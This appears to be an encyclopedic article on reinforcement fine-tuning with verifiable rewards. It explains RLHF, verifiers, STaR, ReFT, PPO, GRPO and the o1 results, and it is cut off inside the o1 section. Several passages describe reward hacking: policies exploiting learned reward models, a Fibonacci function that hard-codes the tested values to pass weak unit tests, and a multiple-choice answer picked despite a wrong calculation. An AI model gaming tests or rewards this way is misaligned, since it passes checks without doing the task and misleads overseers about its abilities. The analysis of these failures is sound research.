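# Reinforcement fine-tuning with verifiable rewards in language and multimodal models

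## How language models are trained, and what a verifiable reward is

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, the program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a report on a family of openly published models, introduced the name. The approach drew wide attention through OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, although OpenAI never published the rewards it used. It drew the most attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with a description of its training. Researchers have since applied the approach to models that read images as well as text.

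RLVR comes late in a model's training, after stages that teach the model to write at all.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, it draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it.

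Pretraining sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The developer runs the model on text from the web, books and code, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the actual next token at each position. According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and one trillion tokens take up about 3 to 5 terabytes.

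Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then fragments about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which starts from the same base model, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and then stops.

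Much of that difference comes from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token, using the same objective as in pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3 used about a million. SFT works well for teaching a format, but a person or another model has to write every answer, and the model is trained towards that one answer without any information about which others would be better or worse.

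A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Early users got it by adding a phrase like "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. It helps with problems that take several steps because the model predicts each token from all the text before it, so a partial result, once written down, becomes input for the next step. For example, a model that adds up the primes below 20 can write 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10, and so on up to 77, instead of having to produce 77 in one step.

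### Learning from human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's choices between answers into a training signal. Suppose a user asks a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer describes a program that "culminated in a successful lunar landing", and another describes people who built a special rocket. Nearly anyone can pick the better answer, but it would be very hard to write down a formula that does.

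The standard recipe has three steps, the first of which is to fine-tune the model on example answers. In the second, people or, often today, other AI models compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. The reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number *r*(*x*, *y*). The predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that these predictions fit the raters' choices. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a 2-point lead for A gives about 88%.

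In the last step, the model, now called the policy, writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The objective also subtracts a penalty equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from that of the model it started as.

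The reward model is the weak point because it only predicts what people would prefer. With enough training against it, the policy can learn to give answers that score well for reasons no rater would endorse. This is called reward hacking, and *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) cites it as a reason for not using neural reward models in the reasoning part of its training.

### A score computed by rule

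A verifiable reward is a function *r*(*x*, *y*, *y\**) of a problem *x*, the model's output *y* and a reference *y\**, which can be a known answer, a set of tests or a stated constraint. A program called the verifier computes the reward by a fixed rule. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the output agrees with the reference and 0 if it does not. No part of the function comes from fitting a network to ratings, so a person could read the rule and work out the reward for any output by hand.

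Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective, including the penalty, but replaced the reward model with a function of this kind. It returned 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They chose the value 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further.

In Lambert's example, the model must sum the primes below 20. By convention, it puts its final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box, as in \boxed{77}. The verifier extracts the 77 from the box, compares it with the stored answer, and returns 1 because they match. Nothing the model wrote before the box affects the score.

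For code, the reference is a set of unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and check its outputs. If the task is to write a function fib(*n*) that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number, the tests might require that fib(0) returns 0, fib(1) returns 1 and fib(10) returns 55. The verifier runs the model's code and returns 1 if all three tests pass. Some developers give partial credit based on the share of tests passed.

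Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to check. The verifier extracts the letter the model chose and compares it with the reference answer. But a model that guesses at random among four options will still earn the reward a quarter of the time.

The Fibonacci example shows why the rewards are called "verifiable". According to Lambert, the method was at first going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. That name fits arithmetic, where each problem has one stored answer, but it fits code less well, because many different programs can be correct and the tests can check them without a stored solution. Instructions such as a limit on the length of a reply can also be checked without a stored answer. Of the 29,946 training prompts that Lambert and colleagues used for RLVR, exactly half were instructions with a checkable constraint, and the rest were mathematics problems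 with one stored answer.

### How it differs from a reward model and from a process reward

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book, distinguishes preference tuning, which trains a model against a learned judge, from RLVR, which trains it against a program. Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's score to the verifier's and got worse results on grade-school word problems than with the verifier alone. This is one experiment in one domain, but it suggests that a learned reward mostly adds noise where an exact check exists.

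Using a verifier also changes what makes training difficult. The 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's textbook of the same name) describes the problem in RLHF as estimating a hidden reward from noisy preferences. A verifier's reward is much less noisy, but it may be rare. On a difficult problem, the policy can sample many answers without finding a correct one, and then it has nothing to learn from.

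The rewards described so far give one score to a whole answer, while a process reward scores each step of the chain of thought. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a network trained on step-by-step labels such as correct, neutral and incorrect. Scoring each step can show where a mistake occurred. Under a plain verifiable reward, a long solution with one slip in its last line gets the same zero as gibberish. The drawback of process rewards is the labelling they require. The lecture notes *RL from Verifiable Rewards* cite a 2023 project that collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

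Some papers use "verifier" for a network trained to predict whether an answer is correct, but by the definition above, such a network is a reward model.

### Hard cases

The reward for a mathematical proof in ordinary prose is not verifiable in the strict sense. There is no reference to match, since two correct proofs of one theorem may not share a sentence, and no fixed rule can determine whether an argument in English holds. If the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can test every inference, and the reward becomes verifiable; *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Lean among its standard verifiers. For tasks where exact references are missing or insufficient, *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) replaces exact verification with learned verification. That may be sensible, but it brings back a trained judge. Kyars uses a broader definition in *What is RLVR?*,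 a reference book on the method, which allows "other reliable forms of verification". A sufficiently dependable model that grades proofs could arguably qualify under that wording.

The second case is a program that passes weak tests. Suppose the model answers the Fibonacci task with a function that returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, 55 for input 10, and 0 for everything else. It passes all three tests and earns the full reward. The verifier applied its rule correctly, but the program is wrong. "Verifiable" therefore means that a program can check the output against the reference, not that the reference captures the task. *RL from Verifiable Rewards* says the signal "cannot be gamed", but this example shows that the claim is too strong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* more accurately says that the method removes the errors of a learned reward model but that weak checks can still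 be exploited. Verifiers can also reject a right answer in an unexpected format.

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the lecture course *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Zhang uses the equation 2*x* + 5 = 17, whose solution is 6. A model might write that 17 − 5 is 10 and that half of 10 is 6. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the reward is 1. Another model might correctly reach 2*x* = 12, then make a mistake and answer 7, for a reward of 0. Zhang says the main risk of the method is that the reward ignores intermediate steps.

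Others see leaving the reasoning ungraded as a strength. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) argues that it frees the model to explore any line of thought that leads to correct answers. The two views are compatible. Over many problems, sound reasoning should earn the reward more often than flawed reasoning that relies on luck, so training favours sound reasoning on average. This effect is much less reliable on multiple-choice questions than on problems with a long numerical answer. But a rising reward is direct evidence only about final answers.

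### Two names for one practice

Papers on this kind of training often call it reinforcement fine-tuning. The term generally means adapting an already trained model by reinforcement learning, but in research it usually means doing so with verifiable rewards. *Visual-RFT++* (2026), for example, has "reinforcement fine-tuning" in its subtitle and defines its reward as 1 if the output equals the known answer and 0 otherwise.

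OpenAI has used the term more broadly. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide describes a service in which customers supply their own grader for accuracy, style or any other criterion. Some of the graders it documents, such as string matching and Python code, are verifiers, but customers can also use another model as a judge, which is not a verifier. *Lecture 5*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, says that developers now mix verifiable rewards with written rubrics and other signals in large training runs, and that the clean distinction between them is mainly a teaching device.

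### Scoring a model that can answer more than once

A language model samples its tokens at random from its predicted probabilities, so it can answer the same problem correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, which is ordinary accuracy. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, pass@*k* equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a probability of about 0.999 of solving it at least once in 64 tries. If *p* is zero, pass@*k* is also zero, however many samples are drawn.

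For this reason researchers use pass@*k* at large *k* to test whether a model can solve a problem at all, and pass@1 to measure how reliably it does so. Guessing can inflate pass@*k* at large *k*, because random picks among four options reach a pass@8 of 0.90.

Majority voting also samples several answers, but returns the most common one. Unlike pass@*k*, it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it can improve a model's answers in actual use. It can also fail when pass@*k* is high. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, 64 samples will almost surely include the right answer, but the vote will almost surely go to the wrong one.

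### Models that also read images

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text. A separate neural network, called an image encoder, typically divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for text tokens. The model then processes them together with the question's tokens and predicts text as before. Since the output is still text, the same verifiers apply. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains such models with a reward that gives weight 0.9 to a correct final answer and 0.1 to following the required output format. A wrong answer in the right format therefore receives a reward of 0.1, and neither part of the reward checks whether the model used the picture.

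## Learning from checked answers before o1, and the GRPO algorithm (2022 to mid-2024)

Researchers trained language models on automatically checked answers for more than two years before the method had a name. The earliest work used ordinary supervised fine-tuning and hardly resembled reinforcement learning. A program compared the model's attempts with an answer key, and the developers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones.

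### STaR: fine-tuning on the attempts that worked

In early 2022, datasets of questions with answers were common, but datasets that also contained worked reasoning were scarce and expensive to make. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, write the reasoning itself. The researchers put about ten worked examples in the prompt, and the model wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each training question. A program discarded every attempt with a wrong answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rest. They repeated this cycle with the improved model until accuracy stopped rising. Each round of fine-tuning started from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

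A question that the model never answers correctly adds nothing to this loop. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues marked the right option in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that leads to it. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and with "grocery cart" marked as correct, the model only has to explain why. They then deleted the hint and trained the model on the explanation as if it had found the answer unaided.

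The STaR paper tested its method on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday situations. GPT-J scored 36.6% when prompted with worked examples, 60.0% after fine-tuning to give the answer directly, and 72.5% after STaR. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% with direct fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps, GPT-J scored 5.8% after direct fine-tuning and 10.7% after STaR, a smaller gain in percentage points.

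The loop needs a model that can already solve some problems, and GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on simple addition. The loop also keeps correct answers reached through bad reasoning. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more randomly to collect more correct answers, more of those answers had bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

### Checking the answer or checking the steps

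Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often solutions with a correct final answer contain a wrong step. They worked at DeepMind with a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. Some of their models learned only from whether the final answer was right, through a loop like STaR's. Others learned from human-written solutions or from human judgments of each step. For each test problem, every model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. Human raters then checked the steps of solutions that reached the correct answer.

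| Training | Selection among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
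| Human-written solutions, then rewards for each step | Reward model trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone got almost as many problems right as imitating human solutions, although the model had seen only five worked examples. But its reasoning was worse. Uesato and colleagues concluded that sound reasoning requires feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitates such feedback. However, the model in the fifth row of the table, which first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers, made about as few hidden mistakes as the one with step-by-step rewards, at least when a reward model picked the solution. The starting point therefore seems to matter as much as the kind of reward. The figures in the last column are also rough, because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% could be as low as 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake, or as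 high as 22.8% if one was enough.

They also found, to their surprise, that reward models trained only on final answers agreed better with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels. Reinforcement learning against such a reward model cut the rate of hidden mistakes from 12.4% to 5.5% without any step labels.

The 800,000 step labels mentioned earlier came from an OpenAI project the following year. Lightman and colleagues trained some reward models on these labels and others on final answers, then used them to choose among candidate solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports a gain of about 8% from step labels. Uesato and colleagues had found a difference of less than one percentage point between the two kinds of reward model when each chose among the same model's solutions. They had fewer than 10,000 step labels,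 which may partly explain why their difference was smaller.

Neither experiment settled which signal is better for training the model that writes the solutions. Step labels were also expensive and unreliable. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 20% of the labels in the OpenAI dataset were wrong. Later projects therefore derived step scores from final answers. Math-Shepherd, as described in *LeanPRM* (2026), samples several continuations from a given step and scores the step by whether they reach the correct answer. DeepSeek later tried process rewards for R1 and abandoned them.

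### ReFT: reinforcement learning against an answer key

In January 2024, *ReFT* (Luong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the filter-and-imitate loop with reinforcement learning proper. The ByteDance researchers first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions, usually for two passes through the data, then trained it on the same questions with PPO, an algorithm explained below. A program extracted the final answer and returned 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong but numeric answer, and 0 if it found no answer. The method used no reward model, so it was already RLVR, ten months before *Tülu 3*.

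ReFT raised the GSM8K accuracy of CodeLLAMA, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 43.6% after supervised fine-tuning to 53.3%, and from 63.7% to 75.3% when the model wrote its reasoning as a Python program. Luong and colleagues also tested a version of STaR that samples new solutions throughout training and imitates the correct ones. It reached 44.7%, or 67.9% with Python. They attributed the difference partly to the fact that PPO makes wrong answers less likely, while the imitation loop ignores them. The loop also lacked PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wrong answers. ReFT needed no additional questions, but it needed much more computation, with 300 passes through the data against 40 for supervised fine-tuning.

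The same experiments produced an early case of reward hacking under a verifiable reward. One multiple-choice question asks for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm. The model calculated 172, which was not among the options, then chose C, which happened to be the correct 198, and earned the full reward. On multiple-choice problems with reasoning in words, Galactica, the other model tested, gained only 0.1 points over supervised fine-tuning. When the options were removed and the models had to give the number, both gained about 5 points.

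### The policy gradient

STaR and ReFT both try to raise the expected reward. Suppose the policy π answers problem *x* with output *y* with probability π(*y* | *x*), and the verifier returns the reward *r*(*y*). The expected reward is the sum over all possible outputs:

*J* = Σ π(*y* | *x*) *r*(*y*)

To improve the policy, the training program needs the gradient ∇*J*, which gives the direction in which to change the parameters so that *J* rises fastest. Only π depends on the parameters, and calculus gives ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this into the sum gives:

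∇*J* = Σ π(*y* | *x*) *r*(*y*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*)

Since each term is weighted by the probability of its output, the sum is an average over outputs sampled from the policy. The program can therefore estimate it by sampling some rollouts, multiplying each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging the results. It doesn't have to differentiate the verifier, so the verifier can be any program.

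Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* explains that the policy gradient update multiplies a direction that makes an output more likely by a number that measures how good the output was. A positive number raises the output's probability and a negative number lowers it. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the update weights every token by the same number.

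STaR approximates this update. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, wrong attempts contribute nothing to the average, so the gradient is the same as in supervised fine-tuning on only the correct attempts.

### Adding a baseline

Raw rewards make a noisy training signal. Suppose a model solves a problem nine times in ten, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The plain policy gradient reinforces each of the nine correct rollouts at full weight, even though success was expected, and the failed rollout contributes nothing to the update.

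The remedy is to subtract a baseline *b*, an estimate of the expected reward on this problem, from the reward *r*. The difference *A* = *r* − *b* is the advantage. With a baseline of 0.9, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.1 and the wrong one has −0.9. The wrong rollout, the most informative one, now gets the largest weight in the update.

Subtracting a baseline *b* does not bias the gradient estimate, as long as *b* does not depend on the sampled output. The probabilities of all outputs always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's own outputs is zero, and so is *b* times that average. A good baseline reduces the noise in the estimate, so training needs fewer rollouts for the same quality of update. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the baseline.

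### PPO: reusing rollouts, with a limit

Writing rollouts is slow, so it pays to take several update steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, corrects for this with a ratio. Let *y*ₜ be the token at position *t*, and let *s*ₜ be the problem together with all the tokens before that position. Then:

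ρₜ = π(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / π_old(*y*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here π_old is the policy that wrote the batch and π is the current one. If the token had a probability of 0.30 when the batch was written and has 0.36 now, the ratio is 1.2. PPO maximises the average over all tokens of:

min[ ρₜ*A*ₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ₜ ]

The clip function replaces a ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε, and one above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. Luong and colleagues set ε to 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1.2, so raising the probability in the example beyond 0.36 gains nothing. For a negative advantage, lowering it below 0.24 gains nothing. The probability can still move past these limits, since clipping only removes the incentive. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms ensures that changes in the wrong direction are still corrected. If the probability of a token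 with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.15, the unclipped term is the smaller one, and its gradient pushes the probability back up.

PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partial solution. For the equation 2*x* + 5 = 17 from the previous section, the value model might predict 0.6 before the policy has written anything, 0.9 after it has correctly reached 2*x* = 12, and 0.05 after it has written *x* = 7. These changes show which step helped and which was the mistake, even though the verifier gives only one score at the end.

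The usual formula, generalized advantage estimation, first measures how far each prediction was off:

δₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)

It then adds up the errors from position *t* onward:

*A*ₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

*V* is the value model's prediction, and *r*ₜ is the reward at position *t*. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model, *r*ₜ is zero before the last token. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and λ sets how much weight the later errors get. If both are 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and *A*ₜ is the final reward minus *V*(*s*ₜ).

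PPO takes a lot of memory and computation. Lambert counts four models in a full PPO setup for RLHF: the policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, the reward model and the value model. Luong and colleagues saved memory by building the value model as one extra layer on top of the policy. Using a separate network doubled the memory and computation but gave about the same accuracy (75.2% against 75.3%).

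### GRPO: the group as its own baseline

In February 2024, Shao and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model. They gave two reasons. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train, because it must make a prediction at every token while usually only the last token gets a score. GRPO instead samples a group of *G* outputs to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of output *i* is:

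*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

The denominator is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Dividing by it puts all problems on one scale, so it makes no difference whether a correct answer is worth 1 or 10. Every token of output *i* gets the same advantage, so GRPO, unlike PPO, cannot give more credit to some steps than to others.

The full objective, which the training program maximises, is the average over problems and sampled groups of:

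(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*L*ᵢ) Σₜ { min[ ρᵢₜ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ ] − β*D*ᵢₜ }

The outer sum runs over the *G* outputs and the inner sum over the *L*ᵢ tokens of output *i*. The ratio ρᵢₜ is PPO's ratio for token *t* of output *i*, and ε limits it as before. *D*ᵢₜ is the KL penalty used in RLHF, computed here for a single token against a frozen reference model, and β is its coefficient.

DeepSeek's papers define the ratio differently. *DeepSeekMath* computes one ratio per token, while the version of the R1 paper in *Nature* (2025) has one ratio per output, π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) / π_old(*y*ᵢ | *x*), which is the product of all the token ratios. The choice can determine whether clipping applies. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, every token ratio is 1.001 and clipping at 1.2 changes nothing, but the ratio for the whole output is about 2.7, far above the limit. The difference disappears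 if the program makes only one update per batch, since π and π_old are then identical and every ratio is 1. Shao and colleagues trained this way, so clipping had no effect on their run. Later researchers changed the clipping, the division by length and the division by the standard deviation.

### The KL penalty

The term *D*ᵢₜ estimates the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model π_ref. For each token, let *u* = π_ref(*y*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ) / π(*y*ᵢₜ | *s*ᵢₜ). Then:

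*D*ᵢₜ = *u* − log *u* − 1

If both models give the token the same probability, *u* is 1 and the penalty is 0. If the policy has raised the probability from 0.25 to 0.50, *u* is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19. The penalty is never negative. Over tokens sampled from the policy, *u* averages 1, so the *u* and −1 terms cancel, leaving the average of −log *u*, which is the KL divergence by definition.

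In the usual PPO setup, the penalty is part of the reward, so it also affects the advantages. GRPO instead subtracts the penalty directly from the objective, which keeps the advantages simple. The penalty has little effect on any one token. In the gradient that Shao and colleagues derive, the weight on a token's gradient is proportional to *A*ᵢ + β(*u* − 1). With their β of 0.04 and *u* = 0.5, the second term is −0.02, while typical advantages are around 1 in magnitude. But the penalty always pulls towards the reference model, while the advantages change sign from one rollout to the next.

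Leaving it out can be costly. When Luong and colleagues set β to zero in ReFT, accuracy collapsed to 0.

### A worked example

With a reward of 1 or 0, the advantages depend only on the share *p* of correct rollouts. The mean reward is *p* and the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so a correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and a wrong one has −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Suppose the policy writes 8 solutions and 2 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct solution gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other groups give:

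| Correct rollouts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 of 8 | none | 0 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none |

On hard problems, GRPO strongly reinforces the rare success and barely penalises each failure. On easy problems, it mainly penalises the rare failure. The advantages in a group add up to zero.

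If all rollouts are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Problems the model solves about half the time are the most useful. If *p* is the fraction of rollouts that are correct, the sum of their advantages divided by the group size is *p* × √((1 − *p*)/*p*) = √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.50 for 4 of 8, 0.43 for 2 of 8 and 0.24 for 1 of 16.

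### The first GRPO run

Shao and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through extra mathematics pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They trained it on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, sampling 64 outputs per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark that was not part of the reinforcement learning data.

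The rewards in this run came from a trained reward model, so GRPO, now the algorithm most closely associated with RLVR, did not start out as RLVR. The reward model was itself trained on labels based on whether answers were correct. It would rarely give two outputs exactly the same score, so groups without any signal would have been much less of a problem than they are with a verifier. But a reward model, unlike an answer key, can go out of date as the policy changes. Shao and colleagues also retrained theirs on new outputs between two rounds of reinforcement learning, which improved the results.

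DeepSeekMath compared several methods on a smaller model with 1.3 billion parameters. Imitating correct solutions worked better when the current policy wrote them than when the starting model had written them all in advance. GRPO did better still, and did best with a process reward for each step. The paper credited GRPO's lead over imitation to its graded rewards and penalties, but GRPO also judged answers with the reward model while imitation used a rule, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

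Reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of majority voting but not pass@*k*. Shao and colleagues concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, but had not improved its fundamental abilities.

### Is GRPO better than PPO?

DeepSeek published a direct comparison of PPO and GRPO on MATH with its *Nature* paper on R1. PPO did clearly worse with its λ at the common default of 0.95, but came close to GRPO when λ was raised to 1.

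The advantage formula suggests why. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. In a long chain of thought, the final reward therefore has almost no direct effect on the advantages of early tokens, which depend instead on the value model's predictions. With λ = 1, the reward reaches every token at full weight, as it does in GRPO.

So GRPO probably doesn't reach much higher accuracy than a well-tuned PPO, but it uses fewer computing resources and has one less network to train well. Combined with a verifier, it needs only two of Lambert's four models, the policy and the frozen reference. The evidence is a single comparison by the company that invented GRPO, though the finding that tuning PPO nearly closed the gap doesn't favor the company's own algorithm.

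### How GRPO amplifies success

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied what policy GRPO reaches after many rounds with rewards of 1 or 0. He left out clipping but kept the KL penalty, partly because Lambert and colleagues had seen reward hacking on checkable constraints when the penalty was weak. He also assumed that each round finds the best policy for the objective, whereas a real run takes only a few gradient steps per round.

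Under these assumptions, the new policy is the reference model with the probabilities of all correct outputs multiplied by one factor and those of all wrong outputs by a smaller one. Correct outputs therefore keep the same probabilities relative to one another, whether the solutions are clumsy or elegant.

The success rate then follows a formula that is easiest to read in terms of odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). If *p*₀ is the reference model's success rate on a problem and *p*ₙ is the rate after *n* rounds, then, leaving out the small constant in the denominator of the advantage:

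odds(*p*ₙ) = odds(*p*₀) × exp( 1 / (β√(*p*ₙ₋₁(1 − *p*ₙ₋₁))) )

The exponential is always greater than 1, so the success rate ends up above the starting rate, provided *p*₀ is neither 0 nor 1. If *p*₀ is 0, the rate stays at 0. For example, with *p*₀ = 0.25 and a very strong penalty of β = 1, the rate rises to 0.77 after one round and 0.78 after two, and settles at about 0.81. With a weaker penalty, it rises almost to 1. For some combinations of β and *p*₀, the rate oscillates instead of settling.

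Mroueh tested this on GSM8K with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, using groups of 16 and β = 0.1. After one pass through the training questions, the average success rate on the test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%. The theory predicts an improvement, but a much larger one. At β = 0.1, the formula gives near-certain success after a single round on any problem that the starting model solves even one time in a thousand. Part of the gap is expected, since the formula describes an ideal optimiser on the problems it trains on, while the test questions were new to the model. The theorem is therefore a better guide to the direction of GRPO's effect than to its size.

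A later version, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, presented at ICML 2026, extends the analysis to several variants of GRPO. Some keep the policy close to the original model, while others mainly keep it close to its most recent version. The paper also covers noisy feedback, which can hurt learning.

Mroueh's experiment best supported the prediction for problems the starting model cannot solve. On test questions that model never solved in 50 samples, the success rate barely changed during training.

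## OpenAI's o1 and the first public evidence (September to December 2024)

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two language models that write a long chain of thought before answering. It also published results for a stronger version, o1, which it released in December. On a difficult mathematics test, o1 scored about 65 percentage points higher than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o, and OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning. The first GRPO run, earlier that year, had raised scores on much easier mathematics benchmarks by about five points.

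According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively. OpenAI wrote that o1 learned during this training to recognise its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and drop an approach that wasn't working. OpenAI didn't name the algorithm or describe the rewards and training problems in the post, and has not disclosed them since.

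### Two curves on a logarithmic axis

The post's best-known figure has two plots of o1's pass@1 accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rises with train-time compute (the computation OpenAI used for reinforcement learning) in the first plot and with test-time compute (the computation o1 uses to answer) in the second. Both plots put compute on a logarithmic axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor.

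A commentator at The Algorithmic Bridge described the growth as more or less linear on this axis. That corresponds to the formula

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*

where *C* is the compute and *a* and *b* are constants. Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same *b* points. If the first tenfold increase takes a model from 40% to 60%, getting to 80% takes 100 times the original compute. The line must also flatten at some point, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

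A developer pays for training once but for test-time compute on every question. The second curve therefore mattered commercially as well as scientifically, because it meant a customer could pay more for a better answer from the same model.

The training curve is better evidence of the effect of reinforcement learning than the comparison with GPT-4o, because it tracks o1 as its training continued, whereas o1 and GPT-4o may differ in ways OpenAI never described. But OpenAI did not state how much compute any point on the curve represents, so nobody outside the company could calculate *b* or check the curve against their own runs.

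### One answer, a vote and a ranking

The AIME has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can check such answers easily, and guessing almost never works. OpenAI tested its models on the 2024 contest in three ways:

| Model | One sample | Vote among 64 samples | Learned scorer picks from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
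| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

(The main text of the post gives GPT-4o's score as 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15, which matches neither figure in its appendix.)

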